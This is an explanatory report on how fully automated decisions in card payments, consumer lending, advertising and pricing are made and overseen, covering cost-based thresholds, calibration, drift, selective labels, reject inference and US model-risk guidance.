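# Fully automated decisions in banking, advertising and pricing, and how they are overseen

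## What is a fully automated decision, and why does no person check each one?

A fully automated decision is one that takes effect without a person considering the particular case. When someone taps a card at a till, software usually approves or declines the payment within moments, and no bank employee sees it. Lenders handle some loan applications the same way. Advertising platforms use software to choose which advertisement appears when a person opens an app, and many online sellers use it to set and revise their prices.

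Most of these systems use predictive models, which are statistical programs, fitted to records of past cases, that estimate a probability or a quantity for a new case. A bank may use one to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, an advertising platform to estimate the probability that a user will click, and a seller to estimate how many units it will sell at a given price. People still shape the result by choosing the data, what the model predicts and the rule that turns the prediction into an action, but they make these choices beforehand, for millions of cases at once.

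### Prediction and decision

The model's estimate for a single case is its score. If a bank's model gives a payment a 3% probability of fraud, the bank still has to approve it, refuse it or ask the customer for more proof of identity. The usual solution is a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this process as a pipeline in which a model uses facts about a person to predict something nobody can yet know, such as whether they will repay a loan, and a decision rule converts the prediction into an action. The simplest rule applies one threshold to everybody.

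The third element is what happens to the person after the decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that designers should model predictions, decisions and outcomes together, because institutions mostly judge these systems on predictive accuracy, and an accurate system can still fail to improve anything. They study courts, hospitals and welfare offices, where an official normally receives the score and can ignore it. With a card payment, no official intervenes and the payment fails once the score crosses the threshold, so the choice of threshold matters even more than in the settings they study.

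Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as a genuine payment it declines, and a false negative is a case it wrongly passes, such as a fraudulent payment it approves. Lowering the fraud threshold catches more fraud but refuses more honest customers, and raising it does the reverse. Only a perfect model would avoid this trade-off, and Baumann gives several reasons why none exists: the data contain measurement errors and omit important facts, and the past decisions they record may reflect old biases.

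### Where the threshold comes from

Sometimes capacity sets the threshold. If a fraud team can phone 1,000 customers a day, the threshold is that day's thousandth-highest score. Liu and colleagues name the other common basis for the threshold, the relative cost of the two errors. In that case, a short derivation gives the exact threshold.

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the bank's loss if it approves a fraud, and M the cost to the bank of refusing a genuine payment. Approving the payment has an expected cost of p × L. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, since a refusal only costs the bank something if the payment was genuine. The bank does better by refusing when

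p × L > (1 − p) × M

Adding p × M to both sides gives p × (L + M) > M, and therefore

p > M / (M + L)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives a general form of the same rule, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. The paper credits the reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan.

Suppose a fraud costs the bank 100 and a wrongful refusal costs it 5. The threshold is then a fraud probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the bank should refuse a payment even if it is 95% likely to be genuine. Twenty wrongful refusals cost as much as one fraud, so the bank loses nothing by refusing up to twenty genuine payments to stop one fraudulent one. The 95% applies only to payments just over the threshold. Payments with much higher scores are more often fraudulent, so the share of genuine payments among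 all refusals is lower. How much lower depends on how well the model distinguishes fraudulent payments from genuine ones.

The loss also varies from payment to payment, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can then have its own threshold. The table uses invented costs, and its last column is L divided by M.

| Loss from a fraud (L) | Cost of a wrongful refusal (M) | Threshold | Genuine payments refused per fraud stopped, at the margin |
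|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 100 | 25 | 20% | 4 |

A bank can refuse a card payment for a laptop but approve one for lunch with the same fraud score. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a study of software that flags malicious edits, uses a similar example, in which it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

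When wrongful flags are the worse error, the threshold rises. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for turning scores into reliable probabilities, gives an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The Wikipedia study also treated wrongful flags as the worse error, and tried weighting them from 1 to 50 times as heavily as missed vandalism. Above 30, the best threshold in its data was 1, which made the filter useless for telling good edits from bad. The study also found that a threshold chosen by testing on real data gave a lower total weighted error than the one from the formula.

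A formula can set a worse threshold than trial and error, partly because many models' scores are not true probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) requires a model to be calibrated before the cost-based threshold is used, meaning that about 5 in 100 payments with a score of 5% are fraudulent. A model can rank payments perfectly from safest to riskiest and still not be calibrated. If every score were twice the true probability, a bank using the 4.8% threshold would start refusing payments at a true risk of 2.4%, where a refusal costs the bank about twice what it saves.

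*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a system with a single fixed threshold needs calibrated scores only at that threshold, because every other score just has to fall on the correct side of it. A bank that varies the threshold with the size of the payment needs scores that are calibrated across the range of thresholds it uses.

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that calibration lets a firm account for the costs after training the model instead of during training. A bank can therefore move the threshold overnight without changing its model. It would then refuse more or fewer people, but a test of the model's predictive accuracy would show no change. Anyone who wants to know how a system treats people has to examine the threshold as well as the model.

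### Whose costs count

The firm chooses L and M. M might include the fee it loses on a refused payment, the cost of handling the angry phone call and some allowance for customers who move to another bank. The customer stranded at a hotel desk is harmed too, but M includes that harm only if the firm decides to count it. Suppose the bank valued the customer's trouble at 20 and added it to its own 5. With the same model and data, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 20%, as in the last row of the table, and the bank would approve every payment with a fraud risk between those two figures.

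L likewise covers only the part of the loss that falls on the firm making the decision, so a firm that can pass the loss to somebody else has less reason to stop the fraud.

A refusal can therefore be correct by the firm's calculation and still do more harm than good when everyone's losses are counted. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* describes the threshold rule as optimal on average across all predictions, but that average is based on losses the firm selected. Advertising and pricing systems often have no single threshold, since they pick the highest-ranking advertisement or the price with the best expected return, but the firm still chooses what to count. A platform that ranks advertisements by expected clicks and revenue gives no weight to a user missing a job opening unless someone includes that in the ranking.

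### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system's overall behaviour, such as its daily refusal rate, and can change the threshold or switch the system off, but does not approve individual decisions. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves decisions or watches the system while it runs. A decision made with a human only on the loop is still fully automated as this report uses the term, because no person considered that case.

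Real systems combine different degrees of automation. A lender may automatically approve low-risk applications and refuse high-risk ones, then send the rest to an employee. Even when an employee is involved, that is weak evidence that a person made the decision. Baumann describes loan officers who present decisions that algorithms had largely settled beforehand, and a customer would have no way to tell. Whether such a decision is legally "solely automated" is a separate question from whether anyone thought about it.

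### The arithmetic of checking every case

Suppose a firm makes 50 million automated decisions a day and gets 0.2% of them wrong. That error rate is excellent by most standards, but it still means 100,000 errors a day. If each reviewer could check 200 cases a day, the firm would need 250,000 reviewers to check every decision. Each reviewer would see an error about once every two and a half days. If an error costs the firm 5, as in the card example, a reviewer who recognised every error they saw would save the firm an average of 2 a day, which would not cover their wage.

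Actual volumes are larger. The card network Visa (2025) reports 329 billion transactions on its cards in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of 901 million a day, including those that other networks processed. Checking them all would take about 4.5 million people, at 200 cases each per day. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Visa processed 72 billion transactions, 10% more than a year before, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). These are counts of transactions, not decisions, so they show only the scale.

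Human review is even less feasible in advertising. In October 2026 the trade publication AdExchanger reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now scores more than a billion advertisements per second, according to Meta's own figure. Many of these scores go into choosing the one advertisement that a user sees, so there are fewer decisions than scores. Even so, checking a single second's scores would take five million reviewers a full day. Meta (2026) also says its system must choose and return an advertisement in under a second, which leaves no time for a person to check the choice, however many staff are available.

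In pricing, the number of decisions depends on how many products a seller has and how often it changes their prices. A hypothetical shop that reprices 100,000 products every hour sets 2.4 million prices a day. Checking them all would take 12,000 reviewers, each checking 200 prices a day.

The argument works for card payments and advertisements because there are so many of them and each is worth little, but it is weaker for mortgages. A lender that receives 1,000 mortgage applications a day could have a person spend an hour on each with a staff of about 125, so leaving people out is a choice to save money. An applicant who is wrongly refused may also lose a house.

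A firm can also review a random sample of its decisions. Fifty reviewers could read 10,000 of the invented firm's 50 million cases in a day. They would expect to find about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 99,980 wrong decisions would stand. This assumes that reviewers recognise the errors they see, which is far from certain.

### Drift and feedback loops

The invented firm's error rate stayed at 0.2% only by assumption. In practice, a model learns from past records and becomes less accurate as conditions diverge from them, which is called drift. For example, thieves change their methods, or a recession makes safe borrowers risky. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's 2018 warning about "zombie predictions" in the criminal courts, where models fitted to data from before a reform keep overestimating the risk that defendants pose after it.

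Drift can make a threshold wrong even when fraud looks the same as before and has only become more common. *Classifier Calibration* gives the example of a model that learned from equal numbers of positive and negative cases and then meets four positives for every negative. The right threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a firm that leaves it at 0.5 will let through many cases it should have stopped.

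In a feedback loop, a system's decisions affect the records that it, or another system, uses to make its next decisions. Digiday's *'Not a big part of the work'* (March 2026) describes Meta's ranking as such a loop, which runs on likes, shares and watch time and so can improve only on what users have already responded to. An advertisement that the system seldom shows collects few clicks, and the lack of clicks then counts against showing it. By October Meta had added a component that describes each advertisement by attributes such as brand and colour, so that the system can use the records of similar advertisements for a new one. Matt Steiner, a Meta vice-president, told AdExchanger that this shortens the learning period but does not remove it.

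Banks face a feedback loop that is harder to see. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder complains and the bank records a loss. When it refuses a genuine one, the payment never happens, and nothing in the records shows it was genuine unless the customer gets in touch. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for the cases the system approved. A model retrained on those records gets plenty of data about its false negatives and very little about its false positives. An employee on the loop, watching a dashboard built from the same records, also sees few of the false positives. Baumann's thesis classifies feedback loops by type and explains how they can make an initial bias grow over time.

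### The oversight gap

If nobody reviews each case, any check on the system has to come from somewhere else. Such a check requires that someone can observe the error, someone is required to look for it, the affected person can contest the decision, and someone is accountable for it. An oversight gap is a place where a system makes errors and at least one of these conditions is not met.

The person affected by an automated decision cannot always tell that it was wrong. A shopper whose card is declined knows at once that something went wrong, but not what score the payment received. Someone who never saw a job advertisement does not know that a system made a decision. A buyer sees a price, but usually not what other buyers were charged. In the last two cases, only the company or an outsider who can compare many users could find the problem.

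The duty to look is separate because a firm may be able to measure its wrongful refusals without being obliged to. By the arithmetic above, it may also have little financial reason to do so. To contest a decision, a person must know about it, be able to learn something of the grounds, and be able to reach someone with the power to reverse it. Answering for an error means that an identifiable party must correct it, pay compensation or face a penalty. That can fail even when everything else works, for instance when a bank, the supplier of its model and the supplier of the data can each blame the other two.

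## How does a bank decide on a card payment or a loan without a person?

When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request for approval to the acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. Software at the issuer approves or declines the payment, and the reply returns to the terminal by the same route. Visa says the issuer answers "within seconds".

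### From the till to the bank and back

Visa runs a fraud model on its network. According to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, the model checks the hundreds of pieces of data in a payment request for more than 500 risk attributes. These include the amount, the time of day, whether the customer is in a shop or online, and whether they have used the account at that shop before. The model's score also draws on up to two years of the account's history, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, a product page for banks. A payment of 900 to an electronics website at 3 a.m. may therefore look risky on one account and ordinary on another.

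Visa supplies the score, and the issuer's staff write rules beforehand that set how its software responds. An issuer might decline any online payment above 500 whose score exceeds a certain level, and ask the customer for a passcode when the score is slightly lower. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a similar arrangement, in which every transaction goes through several models in parallel and the platform applies thousands of business rules in tens of milliseconds. The issuer's software also declines payments for ordinary reasons, such as an empty account or a card reported stolen.

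Visa generally forbids banks that issue its cards to block every payment from one location or one type of merchant, with exceptions for local law and immediate fraud threats. A strict threshold could still turn away many genuine payments from a place where fraud is common.

Card payments are decided too quickly for a person to review them. Mastercard (2024) says its newer fraud model, Decision Intelligence Pro, takes under 50 milliseconds. The model uses generative AI techniques to assess how the account, purchase, merchant and device relate to one another. Scoring in the cloud takes 100 to 120 milliseconds on average, according to a Mastercard product page. A transaction typically takes under 300 milliseconds to go from the customer through the network to the issuing bank, according to AIToolly's *Mastercard's DI Pro*, a news site's summary and therefore weaker evidence than a technical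 specification. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* reports that Mastercard's network handles 70,000 transactions a second at busy times such as December.

If no reply arrives, the payment fails. Visa's April 2024 rules require the acquirer to reverse a transaction when the acquirer, the shop or the terminal receives no response. A reply contains a short response code. In April 2025 Visa added a code, 5C, for payments that the issuer does not support or has blocked, according to *Card Network Mandates*, documentation from the card processor Galileo. The code does not include the score or the rule that the payment broke, so a cashier who sees it cannot tell the customer whether the bank suspected fraud.

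### How many genuine payments do banks refuse?

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell fraud scores or payment processing. Visa claims an average approval rate of 96.3% worldwide for Visa Intelligent Authorization, a product it sells to acquirers, which leaves 37 declined payments in every 1,000. Some of those are declined because of empty accounts, mistyped card numbers or real fraud, and others are genuine payments that a bank wrongly suspected, so 37 in 1,000 is only an upper limit on wrongful declines for that product.

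Visa reports that one Latin American issuer cut the number of false declines by 90% after adopting Visa's fraud score and rule-writing tool. Contentree's *Stopping the decline of good transactions*, a summary of the same case, adds that the value of false declines fell by 70%, approval rates rose 7%, and fraud fell by 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), all within a year. Neither account gives the original rate of false declines, which could have fallen from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. Visa also chose which customer to write about, so the results may not be typical.

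If the bank now makes a tenth as many false declines but they add up to three tenths of the former value, the average false decline is three times as large as before. That is consistent with the bank applying a lower threshold to larger payments, as the cost formula implies. Customers making small purchases, such as lunch, would have benefited more than those making large ones, such as a laptop.

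Mastercard makes a comparable claim for Decision Intelligence Pro, which it says cut false positives by more than 85% and raised fraud detection by 20% on average in its tests (*Mastercard Applies Generative AI Model for Bank Fraud Detection*, 2024). Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so achieving both improvements implies that the new model separates fraud from genuine payments much better. But such tests are subject to the selective labels problem, because the company seldom knows whether a declined payment was genuine.

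Visa estimated from internal data that its score helped banks prevent $25 billion of fraud a year, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Advanced Authorization Blocks $25 Billion In Fraud*. This older estimate covers the fraud that banks stopped, not the money that thieves still took. It also depends on knowing which declined payments were fraudulent, and any genuine payment that Visa mistook for fraud would inflate the total.

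### An online loan application

Software has more time and information to decide on a loan than on a card payment. The US company Upstart, which publishes figures on its automation, runs a lending platform for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Its models assess applicants for personal loans, car loans and loans secured on a home.

The lender must check that the applicant exists and is who they claim to be. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), its second-quarter filing with the US securities regulator, lists separate AI models for verifying identity and income, detecting fraud, and spotting loan stacking, where someone takes out several loans in quick succession. Upstart may have to buy a loan back from an investor if the borrower turns out to be an identity thief or the loan breaches the terms of sale. It paid $22.6 million for buy-backs and related compensation in the quarter, up from an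 immaterial amount a year earlier, but the filing does not separate identity theft from the other causes.

A lender usually gets an applicant's financial history from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of loans, cards and missed payments from many lenders. With the applicant's permission, the lender may also read their bank account records, which show income, rent and how often the balance reaches zero. A default model then uses this information to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay.

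The traditional model is logistic regression, which adds up points for each fact and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a lender starts everybody at −3, adds 0.7 for each missed payment in the past year and adds 0.1 for every tenth of their card limit that they have used. An applicant with no missed payments who has used 60% of the limit gets a total, z, of −2.4. The formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

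converts this into an 8.3% probability of default. One missed payment would raise z to −1.7 and the probability to about 15%. The lender can read from the model exactly how much the missed payment mattered.

Boosted trees are the main alternative. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether their oldest account is more than five years old. The software fits one small tree to the records, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this many times, then adds the trees' results together. The combined model can count a missed payment heavily against someone with one credit card and hardly at all against someone with twenty years of loans. In the logistic model above, a missed payment adds 0.7 in both cases unless the developer adds an exception.

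*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that boosted trees predict default better than the simpler models. But boosted trees are harder to interpret, which matters when a lender must give an applicant reasons for a refusal. To see how their own boosted model treated each fact, Kozodoi and his colleagues had to fit a simple linear model to its predictions and examine that instead.

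### The cut-off and the interest rate

Lenders call the threshold for a loan the cut-off. Suppose a lender earns 800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 6,000 on a default. If p is the probability of default, approving the loan makes money on average when

(1 − p) × 800 > p × 6,000

which simplifies to p < 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8%. This is the same rule as for card fraud, with the lost profit as the cost of a wrongful refusal.

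| Probability of default | Average profit from approving |
|---|---|
| 5% | 460 |
| 10% | 120 |
| 11.8% | about 0 |
| 15% | −220 |
| 20% | −560 |

The applicant with no missed payments has an 8.3% chance of default and gets the loan. With one missed payment, the same applicant is refused, even though about 85 out of 100 such people would repay.

A lender can also charge a risky applicant more instead of refusing the loan. At a 15% probability of default, it breaks even if it earns about 1,060 on each repaid loan, and at 20% it needs 1,500. Upstart sets its prices in roughly this way, using estimates of the cash each loan will return after defaults and early repayments. Lenders can raise rates only so far, because a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and drives away applicants who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. If the score puts a borrower's risk at 15% when it is really 5%, the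 borrower may be approved but pay too much.

The score can also change while the applicant's circumstances stay the same. Upstart publishes an index of how much the state of the economy raises losses on its loans, where 1.0 is normal, and regularly adjusts its lending model to the latest value. According to Upstart (2026), the index rose from 1.49 in early October to 1.53 in early November. Suppose, as a simplification, that a lender with the 11.8% cut-off multiplied every applicant's normal risk by this index. Someone with a normal risk of 7.8% would score 11.6% in October and get the loan, but would score 11.9% in November and be refused.

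Such adjustments do not always protect against drift. Upstart forecasts that the personal loans it made in five quarters (the four from spring 2023 to early 2024, and the last quarter of 2024) will return less than it had aimed for. Lenders learn about this type of error from their records of defaults, though it may take years.

### How many loans does no person examine?

In the first half of 2026, 91% of the loans on Upstart's platform were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives the same share for the third quarter of 2025, so it has stayed level while the business has grown. For the third quarter of 2026, Upstart (2026) reported 574,089 loans worth $4.1 billion and again described more than 90% of its loans as fully automated. At that share, over 516,000 of the quarter's loans were fully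 automated.

The figure counts only the loans that Upstart's platform made, not the applications it refused. The automated share of refusals could be very different, because software can reject a high score immediately, while an applicant whose income it cannot confirm may need an employee to check documents. The wording also covers only Upstart's own staff, and the figure does not show how other lenders work.

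Kozodoi and colleagues describe another fully automated lender, Monedo, which supplied the data for their study. Its software historically accepted 20–40% of applicants.

Much of the appeal of automating loan decisions is that it saves staff time on small loans. Upstart's average loan in the third quarter was about $7,100, and an hour of an employee's time uses up a noticeable part of the profit on a loan that small. Reviewing small loans by hand can use up much of what a lender earns on them, according to a World Bank Group note cited in an October 2026 article on lending in Egypt by the business publication EnterpriseAM. The Egyptian firm Klivvr expects to soon let AI agents make lending decisions without human approval.

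Larger business loans still go to a group of bankers, but software now scores the company and drafts a memo first, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Todd Wilcox, the chief executive of HSBC Egypt, told EnterpriseAM that a failure caused by the bank's AI model would be difficult to defend to depositors.

### Errors that leave no record

Lenders face the same selective labels problem as card issuers, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats it as a problem of missing data. In the invented example below, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. The last two columns show two scenarios that would produce the same records.

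| Applicants | Lender's records | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | unknown | 260 | 380 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | unknown | 140 | 20 |

In world A, 35% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and the lender would have lost 632,000 by approving them all. Refusing them as a group was the right decision, although 260 people who would have repaid went without a loan. In world B, only 5% would have defaulted, and the lender gave up a profit of 184,000 by refusing them. The lender cannot tell which world it is in from the 600 approved loans alone.

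The missing outcomes also make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants, retrained its model on the results and approved more. When they tested the model on previously approved applicants, the estimated default rate among the people it selected was about 1.4%. On a representative group of new applicants, the true rate was about 21%.

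### Guessing the missing outcomes

The usual remedy is reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the data. Lenders can rarely check these estimates, so the method's value is hard to test. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it because the lender Monedo had approved some loans at random, which gave them a test group that represented all applicants, including those Monedo would normally have refused. They note that most earlier studies tested their methods only on approved applicants, and they show that this gives misleading results. Three of the researchers worked at Monedo at the time.

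The table shows some of their results. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The last column shows averages over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| How the lender treats refused applicants | AUC | Defaulters per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 239 |
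| Assumes all would default | 0.668 | 314 |
| Labels them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 251 |
| Assumes a default rate for each band of scores | 0.804 | 240 |
| Gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble all applicants | 0.804 | 235 |
| Uses the authors' method | 0.817 | 221 |

Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted does great damage, because it trains the model to treat all the lender's past refusals as correct. A method called bias-aware self-learning instead predicts outcomes for selected refused applicants and adds them to the training data. It avoids 18 defaults per 1,000 approvals compared with ignoring the refused applicants, a modest but worthwhile gain. The paper that introduced the method concludes that reject inference, the practice of estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, has modest potential. In the paper's simulations, the method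 helped only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, although that limit depended on a population in which just 30% would have repaid.

Most of these methods assume that two people with the same data have the same risk, whether or not the lender approved them. This assumption fails if someone made the decision using information that the model lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an employee who rejects applicants because of a court judgment for debt, even though the model would have approved them. The data later contain approved applicants without judgments, but nothing to show that the judgments mattered. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the benefit of reject inference questionable and warns that in this situation it depends entirely on expert judgment that nobody can test.

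An employee who overrides the software may correct an individual error, but if the reason isn't recorded, the override makes the software's remaining errors harder to estimate. A lender can reduce this problem by recording the reason each time. Kozodoi and colleagues also tested a statistical method that models approval and default together. In their simulations, it became the better choice once employees overrode more than 20% of decisions, but it did badly when there were few overrides.

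Measuring the model's accuracy proved more valuable than trying to improve the model. The method starts with an existing estimate of each refused applicant's probability of default and draws an outcome at random according to that probability. It then measures the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. A lender that used this method to choose its approval rate could raise profit by about 8%, according to the study's calculations. The method still relies on the initial estimates for refused applicants, and its accuracy fell when these were deliberately corrupted, but it remained better than testing on approved loans alone.

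### Getting real outcomes instead

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know whether they repaid. A lender that buys these records can use a real outcome instead of a guess, but it has to assume that the other loan was similar in size, price and timing. Someone who repaid 1,000 to one lender might not have repaid 10,000 to another. The records also omit anybody whom every lender refused, and these are the people the lender knows least about. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that buying bureau data on refused applicants can be unrealistic for some lenders. The bureau-score method in the table is cheaper because it uses the bureau's score for the applicant instead of a repayment record, but it did slightly worse than ignoring refused applicants.

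The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse. This requires no assumptions about who they are, but it costs money. If the lender in the earlier example approved 100 of its 400 refused applicants at random, it would expect to lose 158,000 in world A and to earn 46,000 in world B. Those loans would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, since the lender would see about 35 defaults in world A and about 5 in world B.

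The lender can save money by sampling only applicants just above the cut-off. At a 15% risk of default, 100 loans would lose 22,000 on average, but the lender would learn nothing about people with much higher scores. Defaults harm borrowers too. In world A, about 35 of them would end up with a default on their record for a loan the lender expected them to struggle with.

Upstart keeps some loans on its own books partly to test its models on newer products. At the end of June 2026, these research loans made up 51% of the $1.06 billion of loans it held. Upstart's filing does not describe them as loans approved at random. Unless a lender approves some applicants at random, it can hold test loans for years and still not learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

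A bank can check a suspicious card payment cheaply by texting the customer to ask whether they made it. If the customer says yes, the bank knows the fraud alert was a false positive and can use the answer to retrain its model. If the customer ignores the message or uses another card instead, the bank may never learn whether the original payment was genuine.

### People with thin credit files

Young adults, recent immigrants and people who have always paid in cash may have thin credit files, meaning that a bureau has few past loans or cards to report. The model has less information to tell these applicants apart, and it can disadvantage them even if its probabilities are correct on average.

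Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants have a 5% risk of default and the other 300 have a 30% risk. With full credit files, a good model separates the two groups, and the lender with the 11.8% cut-off approves the 700. With empty files, the model can only give every applicant the average risk, 12.5%. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 12.5% of the group would default. But it is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses all 1,000, including the 700 it would have approved with full files.

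A small change in the mix of applicants reverses the result. If 750 applicants had the lower risk and 250 the higher, the average risk would be 11.25% and the lender would approve everybody. Its expected profit would be 35,000, compared with 345,000 if it could tell the groups apart. Poor information can therefore widen or narrow access, depending on whether the average risk falls below or above the cut-off. When it narrows access, the effect tends to last, because refused applicants cannot build the repayment history that would distinguish them from riskier people.

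Reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, may not help much with applicants who have little credit history, because the good and bad risks among them are probably hard to tell apart. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that their method's gains shrank as good and bad risks became harder to distinguish, since its predictions about refused applicants became less accurate.

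Fewer than half of Egyptian adults have a bank or mobile-money account, according to World Bank figures cited by EnterpriseAM, and some lenders there use phone and utility payments to assess people without a credit history. From April 2027, a new rule will require Egypt's consumer lenders to check an applicant's score at I-Score, a private credit bureau that uses such data, before approving a loan. EnterpriseAM also says that a model trained on a lender's past borrowers can exclude women, informal workers and young people if few of those borrowers came from these groups.

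The strongest claims that machine learning widens access come from companies that sell it. Upstart tells investors that its approach has generally led to more approvals and lower interest rates than traditional lending. Ahmed Abaza, who runs the Egyptian software company Synapse Analytics, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times as many customers with 40% fewer bad loans. With five times as many customers, a 40% drop in the number of bad loans would mean that the default rate fell by 88%, which would be extraordinary. He may instead mean that the default rate fell by 40%, in which case the number of bad loans tripled.

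Abaza also said that clients had not lowered their standards but were processing far more applications. In that case, much of the increase may come from speed. A lender that processes five times as many applications can approve five times as many people while refusing the same proportion of applicants with thin files. To separate the effect of speed from any change in who gets approved, a lender would have to run the old and new models on the same applicants, set both to the same default rate, and count approvals separately for people with thin files. It would also need to approve some applicants at random, because otherwise it could only guess the default rate among people whom only the new model accepts.

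## How do lenders test their models for errors and discrimination?

At large US banks, a model risk team checks whether a model predicts accurately enough to rely on, and a fair-lending team checks whether it puts some groups of applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other.

Model risk teams work from guidance that the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued together on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. According to the OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners and its 1997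 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance issues.

### How a bank checks a model's accuracy

The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition covers fraud and default scores but generally not hand-written rules such as "decline any foreign payment above 500", although such rules can turn away just as many customers.

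A bank normally keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is building, with enough detail to judge the risk of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because models share weaknesses. For example, if a credit bureau changed how it records missed payments, every model that uses those records could start making errors on the same day.

The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which depends on how much business relies on a model and what the bank uses it for. A model that approves credit cards across a $4 billion portfolio would rank high, and one that forecasts calls to a help desk would rank low. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and monitor whether it becomes material. But materiality measures importance to the bank, so a model for a small loan product could get a light check even though its refusals matter a great deal to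 applicants.

Validation checks whether a model works as intended and where it stops working. Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. A bank with an urgent need can start using a model before validation is complete, but regulators then advise it to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. If a model is too complicated to judge by its theory, they can compare its results with another model's or use tools that estimate how much each variable matters.

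The regulators also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, independence to report them and influence to get them fixed. A reviewer who finds a serious error but cannot delay the launch lacks that influence. The regulators let each bank choose its own organisational structure because, in their view, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour.

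Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave 2,000 approved borrowers an average default risk of 7%. It predicted 140 defaults, but 190 borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the total is

√(2,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 11

so an excess of 50 is more than four standard deviations and almost certainly not bad luck. In a recession many borrowers default together, which makes the normal variation larger than this formula suggests, but the bank would still want to know what had changed. It could recalibrate the scores, rebuild the model or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output. Banks repeat such comparisons as part of ongoing monitoring, to catch drift.

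A bank can use outcomes analysis to find out whether it is lending to too many people who default, but not whether it is refusing too many who would have repaid, because it only observes repayment on the loans it makes. This is called the selective labels problem.

Many banks buy models from suppliers that keep the code and data secret. The same principles apply to these models. The regulators advise banks to learn how a purchased model works, have their own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its predictions with actual results.

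### What the accuracy guidance leaves out

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The OCC had already promised not to give smaller banks negative feedback solely because of how often, or how broadly, they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). Lending platforms such as Upstart are not banks, so the guidance affects them mainly through the banks that use their models.

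SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Its examples are financial loss, errors in financial reports and flawed financial and risk management decisions, which are all problems for the bank. A creditworthy applicant who loses a house because of a wrong score also suffers a financial consequence, but the bank loses only the profit on one loan. Discrimination can count as a legal risk because lawsuits are expensive, but how much it counts then depends on how likely anyone is to enforce the law.

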